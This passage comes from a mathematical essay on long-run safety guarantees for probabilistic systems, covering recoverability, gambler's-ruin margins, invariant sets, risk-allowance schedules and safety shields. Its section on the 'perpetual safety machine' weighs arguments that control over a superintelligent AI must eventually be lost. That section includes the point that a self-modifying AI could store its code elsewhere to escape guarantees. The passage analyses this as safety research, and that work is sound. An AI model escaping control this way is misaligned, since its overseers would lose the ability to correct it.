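The requirement can also be written as a separate condition for every time n, chosen in advance, such as hour 5,000. Each condition requires the system to be recoverable at that time with probability at least q. PRISM can calculate the probability for one such time, written F=n. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) calls such requirements "distributional properties", which concern how the probability is spread over the states at successive times.

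If loss is permanent, this requirement limits the total risk, even though the similar per-step requirement does not. A system that becomes lost by time n is still lost at time n, so the chance of loss by time n is at most 1 − q. This holds for every n, and the total risk is the limit of these chances as n grows, so it is also at most 1 − q.

Suppose a company starts 1,000 booking services on the same day. After a year, about 580 are lost and 420 are still running. The per-step requirement applies only to the 420, which all meet it. The fixed-time requirement counts all 1,000, so it fails from hour 103, when the expected share of services lost first exceeds 1%.

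The argument fails if loss is temporary. Suppose each service has a 1% chance of being lost in any given hour, regardless of what happened before, and outside engineers, who are not part of the recovery policy, can rebuild a lost service within the hour. On average, 990 of the 1,000 services are recoverable at any time, and the fixed-time requirement always holds. But the lost services vary from hour to hour, so about 63% of the services have been lost at least once after 100 hours, and that share approaches 100% over time. The requirement therefore sets no limit below 1 on the chance that a given service is ever unrecoverable.

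### Which policy does each operator assume?

The results so far assume a single Markov chain, in which the chance of getting home is calculated under the policy the system actually follows. In a Markov decision process, the requirement might refer to a different policy from the one the system follows.

In PRISM, a plain P≥q[F home] on a decision process requires the system to get home with probability at least q under every policy. This is usually too strict for recoverability, since one possible policy is never to try to get home. An engineer can instead use Pmax, the maximum probability over all policies. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attaches a minimum or a maximum to each probability operator, so an inner operator can refer to the best available recovery policy. A state then counts as recoverable if some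 policy would get the system home with probability at least q.

Suppose the booking agent has a choice in the Disturbed state. It can restore the backup, which leads to Working with probability 0.99 and to Lost with probability 0.01. Or it can wait, which keeps the service in Disturbed, where it takes bookings with a damaged database. An agent that always waits will stay in Disturbed forever after the first disturbance. It still meets P≥1[G Pmax≥0.99[F home]], because restoring the backup would always have a 99% chance of success.

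The waiting agent is never lost, so its total risk is zero, but it also never returns home. Lévy's law does not guarantee a return, because the 99% is the probability of getting home under a policy that the agent isn't following. The agent faces the 1% risk only when the operators restore the backup. If they do so after every disturbance, the system is the original booking service again, with a total risk of 1.

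Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, distinguish two conventions for assigning policies to a formula's probability operators. Model checking allows each operator its own policy, while synthesis, which looks for a policy that satisfies the formula, uses the same policy throughout.

For this agent, the result depends on the convention. The outer probability is 1 with separate policies if the agent waits, but 0 with a single policy whatever the agent does. By Lévy's law, a run that always stayed recoverable under its own policy would return home infinitely often. It would then be disturbed infinitely often and have to restore the backup each time, and the probability that infinitely many restores all succeed is zero.

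Finding a single policy that satisfies a nested formula can be difficult. Ohlmann and colleagues provide an algorithm for a limited class of safety formulas and report that the problem remains open for the wider safety class of PCTL. Even that wider class excludes F, because no finite part of a run can prove that the system will never recover.

Separate policies make sense for a robot that explores without risk of loss and returns only once, at the end of its mission. Its total risk is at most 1 − q because that return is its only recovery attempt. A booking service that has to recover repeatedly needs a requirement on the policy it will actually follow, including every restore.

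## Can a safety margin protect a system for ever?

The booking service has one backup, so a single failed restore destroys the service permanently. Its operators could instead keep several copies and make new ones between faults, so that only a series of failed restores would destroy it. If the number of copies tended to grow, the total risk over an indefinite run could be small, even though faults would never stop.

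The margin here is the number of bad steps in a row it would take to lose the system. It might be the number of verified backups, spare servers or engineers who can step in. Suppose that at each step the margin grows by one with probability u and otherwise shrinks by one, regardless of earlier steps, and that the system is permanently lost when the margin reaches zero. Mathematicians call this problem gambler's ruin. The margin is the gambler's money, each step is a bet of one coin, and the casino has unlimited funds.

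Let h be the chance that a margin of one ever falls to zero. The agent's backlog of database changes moved in the same way, with u = 2/3, although for that agent reaching zero meant getting home. The same reasoning gives:

h = (1 − u) + uh²

The solutions are 1 and (1 − u)/u. When u is above one half, the second is smaller, and it is the correct one. This is because the chance of ruin within n steps is zero when n is zero, and the equation keeps it from exceeding the smaller solution as n grows.

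To lose a margin of i, the system has to fall by one i times, so the chance of ruin is:

((1 − u)/u)ⁱ

With u = 0.6, the ratio is 2/3. The chance of ruin is 1.7% from a margin of 10 and 0.03% from a margin of 20. These are the total risks over an endless run in which 40% of steps go badly.

| Chance of growth u | Ruin from a margin of 10 | Ruin from a margin of 20 | Margin needed for a total risk of 1% |
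|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% | 45% | 116 |
| 0.55 | 13% | 1.8% | 23 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.02% | 0.000004% | 6 |

The result depends heavily on u. Operators who believed that u was 0.6 might start with 12 copies and expect a total risk below 1%. If u was really 0.51, their total risk would be 62%.

A system with a growing margin can also break the per-step requirement and still be fairly safe. With u = 0.6, a service at a margin of one has a 40% risk of loss at the next step, far above the 1% that a 99% threshold allows. But if the service starts with ten copies, it has only a 2.6% chance of ever being down to its last one. Its margin grows by 0.2 per step on average, so a service that survives returns to a margin of one only a limited number of times. This keeps the sum of its risks finite, which is necessary for it to survive for ever. The original booking service is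 certain to be lost, even though its risk never exceeds 1% at any step.

### Fair odds and full shelves

A margin can protect a system for ever only if it tends to grow, which requires u to be above one half. When u is exactly one half, the equation for h becomes (1 − h)² = 0, so h = 1 and ruin is certain from any starting margin, though it may take a very long time. From a margin of 10, about 8% of systems survive 10,000 steps and 0.8% survive a million, and the average time to ruin is infinite. When u is below one half, the equation's other solution, (1 − u)/u, is above 1 and can't be a probability, so h = 1 and ruin is again certain.

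Even that is not enough if the margin has a ceiling. Suppose the operators have room for only M copies, and a good step at the ceiling leaves the margin unchanged. From any margin, M bad steps in a row would lose the system, so each block of M steps carries at least a (1 − u)ᴹ chance of loss. That chance may be tiny, but it does not shrink as the run continues, so the system is certain to be lost eventually.

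To find the average life, let tᵢ be the average time that the margin takes to fall from i to i − 1. With u = 0.6, the margin stays at the ceiling for an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps before it falls. At lower levels, a good step means that the margin has to fall from i + 1 first:

tᵢ = 1 + 0.6(tᵢ₊₁ + tᵢ), which gives tᵢ = 2.5 + 1.5tᵢ₊₁

Each one-level drop therefore takes, on average, more than 1.5 times as long as the drop from the level above. Adding these times gives an average life of 15(1.5ᴹ − 1) − 5M steps for a system that starts with a full margin.

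| Ceiling M | Average life in steps | At one step an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 33 days |
| 20 | 49,764 | 5.7 years |
| 30 | 2.9 million | 328 years |
| 50 | 9.6 billion | 1.1 million years |

The service's average life grows exponentially with the ceiling M. Once M is large, adding room for ten more copies multiplies the average life by nearly 58. But a service that starts with ten copies lasts only 33 days on average if the ceiling is ten, whereas it has a 98.3% chance of lasting for ever if there is no ceiling.

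The longer lifetimes also depend on copies failing one at a time. Suppose each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of an event that destroys every copy, such as the theft of an administrator's password. Then the total risk is 1 even without a ceiling, and the average life cannot exceed a million steps, or 114 years at one step an hour, however many copies there are.

Insurers face a similar problem. Premiums raise an insurer's surplus, claims lower it, and the company fails when the surplus runs out. The classical theory of insurance risk let the surplus grow without limit, which gave a well-run company a chance of surviving for ever. In 1957, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti objected that no real company would do this. He asked instead how a company could pay its shareholders the most before ruin, if they valued early payments more than late ones. For a surplus that moves up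 or down by one unit, the best rule is to pay out everything above a fixed level. This caps the surplus, so the company is certain to fail eventually.

The operators of an AI system have much the same incentive. Storage costs money, and engineers on standby for an emergency could be doing other work. An operator who trims the margin whenever it looks generous unintentionally caps it, and may still be able to report an excellent margin every month.

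### Bounded systems need an invariant set

Ruin under a ceiling can also be certain when the margin is not a whole number and does not move in steps of one. Tkachev and Abate prove a result that covers quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or position. It requires the set of safe states to be compact, which in ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its own edge. It also requires the probabilities for the next state to vary continuously with the present state. If the safe set then contains no invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system is certain never to leave once inside, the chance of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state.

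Without assuming a minimum risk at each step, Tkachev and Abate show that if a system has no invariant set, there is a number of steps m and a number ρ below 1 such that its chance of staying safe for m steps is at most ρ, wherever it starts. The chance of surviving k such blocks is then at most ρᵏ, which falls to zero as k grows. For the margin with a ceiling and u = 0.6, m is M and ρ is 1 − 0.4ᴹ.

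A recent theorem makes the condition more concrete. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider a system whose next state is f(x, d), where x is the present state and d is a random disturbance. They assume the following:

- The function f is continuous.
- Each disturbance is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution.
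- The disturbances lie in a compact set, and every neighbourhood of every point in that set has a positive probability.
- The safe set is compact.

They prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. This is a set of states that no permitted disturbance, however improbable, can push the system out of.

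One direction is easy because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other direction, let V(x) be the chance of staying safe for ever from state x, and suppose V is positive somewhere. Compactness and continuity ensure V attains its maximum at some state.

At a state with this highest value, V is the average of V over the possible next states, where leaving the safe set counts as 0. No next state can have a higher value, so the next state must also have the highest value, with probability 1. The system therefore stays among the states with the highest value and never leaves the safe set, so the highest value is 1 and the states that have it form an invariant set.

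We still need to show that this set is robust. Suppose some permitted disturbance could push the system out of it. Because the set is closed and f is continuous, every sufficiently similar disturbance would push the system out too. Together these disturbances have a positive probability, but the system leaves the set with probability zero, so no permitted disturbance can push it out.

The result does not apply to an unlimited margin, because the possible margins 1, 2, 3 and so on are unbounded and the safe set is therefore not compact. Such a system has no invariant set, since i bad steps in a row can destroy a margin of i, yet with u = 0.6 it has a positive chance of lasting for ever. The proof fails at its first step, because V(i) = 1 − (2/3)ⁱ rises towards 1 and has no highest value. Adding an imaginary infinite margin would make the set compact. That state would be an invariant set, since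 gaining or losing one copy leaves an infinite stock unchanged. When a system with an unlimited margin survives for ever, its margin grows towards infinity but is finite at every step.

No real system can keep adding backups, money or engineers for ever. A margin could also consist of computation, such as a majority vote among more and more repeated answers from an agent, but each increase takes more computing time.

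### Reaching the invariant set

A system can start outside an invariant set and still have a good chance of lasting for ever, provided that it soon gets inside. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is simple enough to check by hand. A point moves in a disc of radius 1, and the system is safe while the point stays in the disc. If its distance from the centre is r, its next distance is:

r × |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|

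Here the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. The worst value, d = 1, multiplies r by 0.9 + r². This pushes the point outwards only when r² is above 0.1. The inner disc with r² ≤ 0.1, which has a tenth of the area of the whole disc, is therefore a robust invariant set.

Such a large disturbance is extremely unlikely, because the standard deviation of d is only about 0.07. A typical step roughly halves the distance from the centre, so a point that starts at a distance of 0.45, outside the inner disc, will almost certainly be inside it after one step. Wu and colleagues certify that this point has at least a 94.09% chance of staying safe for ever. They use a finite number of samples and don't need to know the distribution of d. The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence over the choice of samples.

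The 94.09% figure is 0.97², because the point takes at most two steps to enter the inner disc and each step has a guarantee of 97%. An earlier method for finite horizons, applied to the same example, also guarantees 97% per step. Because it does not use the invariant set, its bound after n steps is 0.97ⁿ, which is below 5% after 100 steps.

The certified region can be much larger than the invariant set. In this example, the certified region covers about 87% of the disc, although the guarantee is weaker near the edge. In a six-dimensional system, the invariant set fills 6.5% of the safe set. States certified to have at least an 80% chance of staying safe for ever fill 19%, and those certified to have at least a 50% chance fill 73%.

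### A small error in the model

Guarantees of permanent safety are fragile because proving that a set is invariant requires an exact statement of what can happen. Tkachev and Abate take a system that is certain to stay safe for ever if it starts inside its invariant set, and change it slightly. At each step, with probability δ, the altered system ignores its ordinary rule and jumps to a random state, which may be unsafe. They show that a small enough δ makes the two systems' one-step predictions as close as we like, but that the altered system has no chance of staying safe for ever, however small δ is.

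If δ is one in a trillion, no realistic test could tell the two systems apart. An engineer might prove that the booking service can never leave its invariant set, using a model that is correct except that it omits a one-in-a-trillion hazard. The total risk would then be 1 instead of 0.

Guarantees for a finite horizon don't have this weakness. Over a million steps, an omitted hazard of one in a trillion per step adds at most one in a million to the risk. An engineer who can limit the model's error at each step can therefore limit the total error over any fixed number of steps, but not over an endless run.

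### What a better policy can do

So far the policy has been fixed, but operators can also react to events, for example by shutting down some services when the margin gets low. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) extends the result to systems in which an agent chooses actions. The paper calls a set weakly absorbing if at least one policy can keep the system inside it with probability 1. When the odds vary continuously and the sets of safe states and possible actions are compact, every policy has a total risk of 1 if the safe set has no weakly absorbing subset.

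One example is a power network that supplies two towns. Each town has a wind farm and an energy store, and the towns share a nuclear plant. The operator sets the plant's load and divides its output between them. The stored energy is a safety margin, limited by the capacity of each store. If calm weather and high demand could last long enough to drain a store whatever the operator did, a shortage would eventually be certain, and making calm weather rarer would only delay it. If the plant could always make up the worst shortfall, the operator could keep both stores above a minimum for ever.

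Without compactness, a safe policy can exist for every finite horizon even when none exists for an infinite one. In another example from Tkachev and colleagues, an agent may choose any whole number at the start. The number then falls by one at each step until it reaches 1, which we can treat as the lost state. The agent can choose a number large enough to survive past any given deadline, but every countdown eventually reaches 1. So the best possible chance of surviving n steps is 1 for every n, but the chance of surviving for ever is 0.

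### A published guarantee that was wrong

Mistakes about these questions are easy to make, even in published proofs. A 2021 paper, *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems*, offered a way to keep a system safe for all time with probability 1. A barrier function gives each state a number h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so h is a kind of continuous margin. In a system without noise, the controller only has to ensure that the rate at which h falls never exceeds h itself. Then h shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵗ, where t is time, and never reaches zero. The 2021 paper applied the same condition to the average rate of change of h in a system with noise.

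The theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a one-line counterexample, which is Brownian motion, the continuous version of the fair walk, with h equal to the position. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is above −h while h is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. But Brownian motion, like the fair walk, is certain to reach zero eventually, so the total risk is 1, not 0 as the theorem implies.

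The original proof split time at the moments when h crossed a chosen level, then dealt with the intervals between crossings in order. This works only if the intervals eventually cover all time. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any period starting at that moment, however short. The intervals in the proof then all shrink to a single instant, and the proof covers nothing after it. So and colleagues cite five other papers that had used the guarantee.

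They also prove that a stricter condition works, using a reciprocal barrier function, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. To meet this condition, the controller has to push the system away from the edge with a force that grows without limit as h approaches zero, which no motor can supply. The force also has to grow fast enough. If the noise has constant variance 1, an average push of 1/(2h) keeps the system from ever reaching the edge, but a push of 1/√h leaves a positive chance of reaching it, even though that push also grows without limit.

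Digital controllers have a further difficulty, because they act at separate moments and the disturbance between two actions may be too large to correct. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the next state is the controller's chosen value plus noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The system is safe while its state is between −1 and 1. Even if the controller makes the best choice, which is to aim for the middle, the system has about a 32% chance of leaving the safe range at each step. Its chance of staying safe for ten steps is about 2%.

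A wider safe range only delays failure. If the system is safe between −6 and 6, the risk per step is about two in a billion, which gives a half-life of 350 million steps, or 11 years at one step a second. Normally distributed disturbances can be any size, so no bounded range can be an invariant set. Cosner and colleagues therefore calculate the risk over a fixed number of steps. Wu and colleagues can give guarantees that hold for ever because they assume that disturbances have a known maximum size.

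We can hardly tell from data which assumption is right. Suppose the safe range runs from −8 to 8, and we change the model so that no disturbance exceeds eight standard deviations. This removes events that would happen about once in 800 trillion steps, but it changes the total risk from 1 to 0.

### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy has argued for years that nobody can keep a superintelligent AI under control permanently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compares the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he says is impossible in the same way as a perpetual motion machine. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that no safe design for superintelligence exists. It reduces AI safety to perfect security for all present and future devices and software, which it holds to be impossible.

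*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, breaks the podcast argument into its premises. These include the familiar ones about self-modification, attackers and the limits of proof, as well as the premise that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Permanent safety would also require the most complex software ever written to remain free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and no complex software has ever stayed bug-free indefinitely. A system that modifies itself can also store some of its code elsewhere in the world, so a guarantee about the original program may no longer apply to the system.

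The analogy with perpetual motion adds little to these premises. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a corresponding law for safety. The theorems about invariant sets give a better argument. People have finite margins, such as money, computers and attention, against a dangerous AI system. If the relevant states of the world form a compact set, permanent safety requires a range of safe conditions that no attack, accident or self-modification can take the world out of. If no such range exists and the theorems' other assumptions hold, control is certain to be lost eventually.

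In this form, the argument no longer has to assume that the risk at each step stays above some fixed level, because Tkachev and Abate's theorem provides a minimum risk for each block of steps. The premise about code stored elsewhere also matters more, because it means that an invariant set has to describe the surrounding world as well as the program. The forum post *designing for perpetual control* asks whether some initially stable configurations could prevent hidden or cascading modifications from shifting a machine onto an unsafe path, which is close to asking whether a robust invariant set exists.

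The argument is valid, but its main premise is unproved. The theorems show that a bounded system needs an invariant set to last for ever, but they don't establish whether a given system has one. Some invariant sets are easy to imagine, such as the states in which people have destroyed the AI system and can never rebuild it. It is harder to tell whether a superintelligent system could remain useful inside one. The impossibility of perfect security is some evidence that it could not. But the point in Wu and colleagues' disc stays safe despite constant disturbances, because even the largest of them is too weak to push it out.

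For the same reason, the premise about bugs is too strict. A system only has to avoid permanent loss, and it can do that even if it has bugs. With u = 0.6, something goes wrong at 40% of all steps, yet a system with a margin of 10 and no ceiling has a 98.3% chance of never being lost. An argument for Yampolskiy's conclusion would need to show that some bugs will be beyond recovery and that the chance of meeting them does not fall quickly enough.

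Continual self-improvement also makes the theorems harder to apply. If the abilities of AI systems, their defenders and their attackers all grow without limit, the states no longer form a compact set. The outcome may then depend on whether the margin tends to grow or shrink, as it does for the gambler. Improvement could help either side. *On Controllability of AI* gives a reason for pessimism by pointing out that safety mechanisms often add code and new targets for attack. If each new safeguard made bad steps more likely, u might fall below one half once the margin passed a certain size. In that case the margin would keep falling back from that size, and loss would be certain even without a fixed ceiling.

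A proof that control cannot last for ever would not show that it will be lost soon. Fridman asked about the next hundred years. The system with a ceiling of 50 has a total risk of 1, but at one step an hour it lasts for an average of 1.1 million years, and its risk over a century is about one in 10,000. To predict the next hundred years, Yampolskiy would need to estimate the size of the risks, and he cannot get that estimate from the analogy or the theorems.

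## How fast must the allowed risk per step shrink?

Operators who cannot find an invariant set can still decide how much risk to accept at each step. To keep the total risk within a limit ε, such as 1%, they can set an end date and divide ε among the steps before it. If they want the system to run indefinitely, they can instead shrink the allowed risk per step fast enough that its sum over all steps never exceeds ε.

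### Dividing the risk of a finite run

If the run will last T steps, the simplest plan is to allow a risk of ε/T at each step. The allowances add up to ε, and the total risk cannot exceed their sum because of a rule called the union bound. For any events A₁, A₂, ..., A_T:

P(at least one of them happens) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + ⋯ + P(A_T)

The right-hand side counts every run in which at least one of the events happens, and counts a run more than once if several of them happen. The sum is therefore never less than the probability that at least one event happens, even if the events are not independent.

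Here Aₙ is the event that the system becomes lost at step n. Its probability is at most the per-step risk pₙ, since the system must also have survived every earlier step. If ε is 1% and the run lasts a million steps, each step may carry a risk of one in 100 million. At exactly that risk per step, the product formula gives a total risk of 0.995%, so the union bound of 1% is only slightly too high.

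The shares don't have to be equal. The operators could reserve half of the 1% for a dangerous database migration on the first day and spread the rest over the remaining steps. However they divide it, the booking service is far from meeting the limit. It would make about 9,900 recovery attempts in a million steps, so each attempt's chance of failure could be at most about one in a million, but it is currently one in 100.

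Aviation regulators have used similar arithmetic for decades, applying the union bound to causes of failure instead of steps. Certification guidance for large aircraft says that any catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. According to the European guidance, this figure is based on the record of past aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by system faults. The regulators therefore aimed for at most 10⁻⁷ per hour from all system faults together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

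The guidance also describes such a failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring in the fleet, which fits the description. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have six such accidents on average. Both numbers depend on airlines eventually retiring their aircraft.

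### Renewing the allowance

An AI service may have no retirement date. If the booking service survives its million steps, the operators will probably want to keep it, and they may allow another 1% risk for the next million. They are then back to a fixed threshold of 99%, applied to each period of a million steps instead of to each step. At one step a second, a period lasts less than 12 days, so the half-life of 69 periods is a little over two years.

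If the time horizon moves forward with the system, the risk allowance is continually renewed. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a framework that monitors an AI system after its release and intervenes when the risk from its data, hardware or models rises too high. To keep all three components below their separate risk ceilings for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, the framework can allow each component a δ/(3T) chance of exceeding its ceiling at each step. With δ at 1% and T at 1,000, that chance is about three in a million. The proof also subtracts any calibration error from this allowance, so the error in the monitor's probability estimates can't be larger than the allowance itself.

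The guarantee covers the next T steps from the present, so after each step it covers a new stretch of T steps with the full δ available again. In Banerjee and Raju's framework, a later intervention may bring the risk back down after it exceeds a ceiling, so exceeding the ceiling is not permanent. If it were permanent, a system with a constant risk of δ/T per step would meet the guarantee at every moment and still be certain to fail eventually. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also analyses safety over a forecast horizon, for a self-driving car in changing traffic.

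For a system that runs indefinitely, Banerjee and Raju show that, under one set of assumptions, the amount by which the risks exceed their ceilings shrinks to zero with probability 1, though smaller and smaller excesses may continue forever. Under a stricter assumption, that a measure of the excess falls on average by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the chance of any later excess above a given size falls geometrically with time. They call this a stringent condition that someone would have to demonstrate for each system. Their medical example uses assumed numbers to illustrate the method, so it does not test the condition. A return to acceptable risk in the long run also cannot undo a permanent loss that happens before then.

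### Schedules for an endless run

Equal shares are impossible in an endless run, because any positive share repeated forever adds up to infinity. The shares must sum to at most ε. The union bound then limits the total risk to ε, since it also holds for an infinite list of events.

One suitable schedule allows a risk of ε/(n(n + 1)) at step n. Since 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), most of the terms cancel in the sum, and the first n allowances add up to ε(1 − 1/(n + 1)). This total approaches ε but never reaches it. Another schedule allows ε/2ⁿ at step n, which halves at every step, and its total also approaches ε.

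With ε at 1%, both schedules allow a risk of 0.5% at the first step. At step 1,000, the first schedule allows about 10⁻⁸, whereas the halving schedule allows about 10⁻³⁰³. No test could distinguish a risk that small from zero, and from about step 1,070 an ordinary computer would round the allowance to zero. The system could then take only actions with no risk. Both schedules give the same guarantee, but the first, which shrinks more slowly, lets the system take actions with some risk for much longer.

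Even the slower schedule allows half of the total risk at the first step, which few operators would want. They can delay the decline by choosing a number N and allowing this much at step n:

εN/((n + N − 1)(n + N))

The sum is still ε, by the same cancellation. With N at one million, the first step gets an allowance of about one in 100 million, the same as in the plan that divided 1% equally among a million steps. The allowance at the millionth step is about a quarter of that, and half of the 1% remains for all later steps. Compared with the equal division, this schedule reduces the allowance by at most a factor of four during the first million steps, and it keeps the total risk within 1% however long the system runs.

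| Step n | ε/2ⁿ | ε/(n(n + 1)) | Delayed schedule, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000,000,000 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A schedule of ε/n shrinks too slowly because its sum is infinite, like that of the earlier risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It allows the whole 1% at the first step and another 0.5% at the second. After a million steps the allowances add up to about 14%. If a system used its full allowance every time, its chance of survival would take nearly 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half. The practical problem is therefore that the total risk can exceed the 1% limit by the second step.

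The dividing line between schedules with a finite sum and those with an infinite sum lies close to 1/n. For example, a schedule proportional to 1/(n(log n)²), starting at n = 2, has a finite sum even though it shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n. There is no slowest schedule with a finite sum, because for any such schedule another shrinks more slowly and still has a finite sum. The operators therefore have to choose a schedule based on when they expect to need to take risks.

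The count of steps must also continue through restarts and new versions. If a shield resets to n = 1 after every software update, each update allows another 1% of risk.

### A shield with shrinking thresholds

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a schedule of this kind into a shield for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent has a task policy for earning rewards and a backup policy whose only goal is to avoid breaking the safety requirement. The requirement may depend on earlier events. In one test, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

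Before each action, the shield checks how likely the system would be to break the requirement at any later time if it took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy forever. If this probability is below the threshold for that step, εₜ, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. For an endless run, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest thresholds of 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), with t starting at 0. These add up to ε because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ⋯ equals π²/6.

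Their Theorem 1 assumes that the backup policy's risk is below ε from every initial state and that the thresholds add up to at most ε. It concludes that the total risk of the shielded system is at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. Starting from the last task action that the shield allows, the risk is below that step's threshold. The proof uses the union bound to add the thresholds of the earlier steps, but it omits any risk from the backup policy's actions before that last task action.

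Because of this omission, the total risk can exceed ε. Suppose that ε is 1% and a service starts in the Disturbed state. The threshold is 0.01% at the first step and 0.95% at the second, and the later thresholds add up to less than 0.04%. At the first step, the shield blocks the task policy, and the backup policy restores the database with a 0.9% chance of permanent loss. If the restoration succeeds, the task policy proposes an upgrade that also has a 0.9% chance of destroying the service. The shield permits the upgrade because 0.9% is below 0.95%, and no later step carries any risk. Every condition of the theorem holds, yet the total risk is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%.

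The result holds with a small correction. Let b be the chance of loss if the backup policy took over now and kept control. When the backup policy acts, b stays the same on average. When the shield permits a task action, b afterwards averages less than εₜ, so the action raises b by less than εₜ on average. Once the system is lost, b is 1. The chance of being lost by any given step is therefore no more than the average value of b at that step, which is at most the initial value of b plus the sum of the thresholds. Under the theorem's assumptions, this sum is less than 2ε. To keep the total risk below ε, the operators can reserve half of ε for the backup policy's initial risk and half for the thresholds. If the backup policy starts with no risk, the original limit of ε holds.

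The theorem also assumes that the shield uses the true risks when it compares them with the thresholds. If the shield estimates the risks from data, a further theorem in the paper shows that the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Σδₜ, where δₜ is the chance of a wrong estimate at step t. The paper sets δₜ to the same number at every step, so in an endless run the sum is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. To avoid this, δₜ must also shrink fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite.

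### What the experiments tested

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested the shield on nine tasks in small simulated worlds, including a media buffer that must not run empty, a slippery bridge over lava and a simplified Pac-Man. The episodes lasted 40 to 400 steps, and the agent had to have a 95% to 99% chance of staying safe for a whole episode. They trained each method ten times on every task and measured its safety over the last 100 episodes of training.

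A version of the shield that learned the risks from experience was safe in 96.1% of media episodes, against a target of 96%, and in 99.8% of episodes on one of the bridges, against a target of 95%. In the Pac-Man game, which has more than 8,000 states, it was safe in only 89.4% of episodes, against a target of 99%. A version that knew the exact transition probabilities was safe in 99.7% of episodes of the same game, so the shortfall seems to come from learning the risks rather than from the shield's rule.

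Two further sets of tests used images from the Atari game Seaquest, with episodes of up to 27,000 steps, and from simulated robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps. Both used a threshold of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee. The shield estimated each risk from 512 imagined futures, but the paper's formula requires more than 100,000 at the stated accuracy and confidence.

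Shielding still made the agents much safer. In one robot task, it cut the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, while the average reward fell from 22.2 to 17.3. If the rate is per step, the shielded robot still broke the rule about five times per episode. None of the experiments tested an endless run, which would need a summable schedule.

### Fewer failures or no first failure

Some methods aim to make failures rarer instead of limiting the chance that one ever happens. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains simulated robots that can fail, return to the start and try again. The robots learn what counts as a failure only by failing, so the paper accepts that some failures during training are unavoidable.

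In a method by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a robot screens its actions with a safety critic, a learned estimate of the chance of failure that is trained to err on the high side. The robot draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, the chance of failure in an episode is, with high probability, at most a chosen limit χ plus terms for estimation errors and the size of the update. In five simulated settings, their method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

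The limit applies separately after each update, so if χ is 1% and the correction terms are negligible, the robot could fail 10,000 times on average in a million episodes. Tightening the limit to χ/√t in episode t would greatly help a robot that can start again after a failure. It would fail at most about 20 times on average in those million episodes, and the share of episodes that end in failure would tend to zero.

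A proof that the number of failures grows more slowly than the number of episodes guarantees almost nothing for a system that cannot start again, because it is compatible with a total risk of 1. Suppose the risk in episode t is 0.01/√t. The chance of a million episodes without a failure is then about two in a billion. Because 1/√t shrinks more slowly than 1/t, the sum of the risks is infinite, and a first failure is certain in the long run.

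### How discounting hides a horizon

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later events. A safety constraint with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, may count a loss at step n as γⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1 and require the average count to stay below ε. Such a constraint does not limit the total risk of an endless run, even though it includes every future step, because later losses count for less.

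But γⁿ⁻¹ is also the chance that a run reaches step n if it has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. The constraint therefore limits the chance of loss before the run stops at random. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is only 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

A constant per-step risk p gives a discounted count of:

p/(1 − γ(1 − p))

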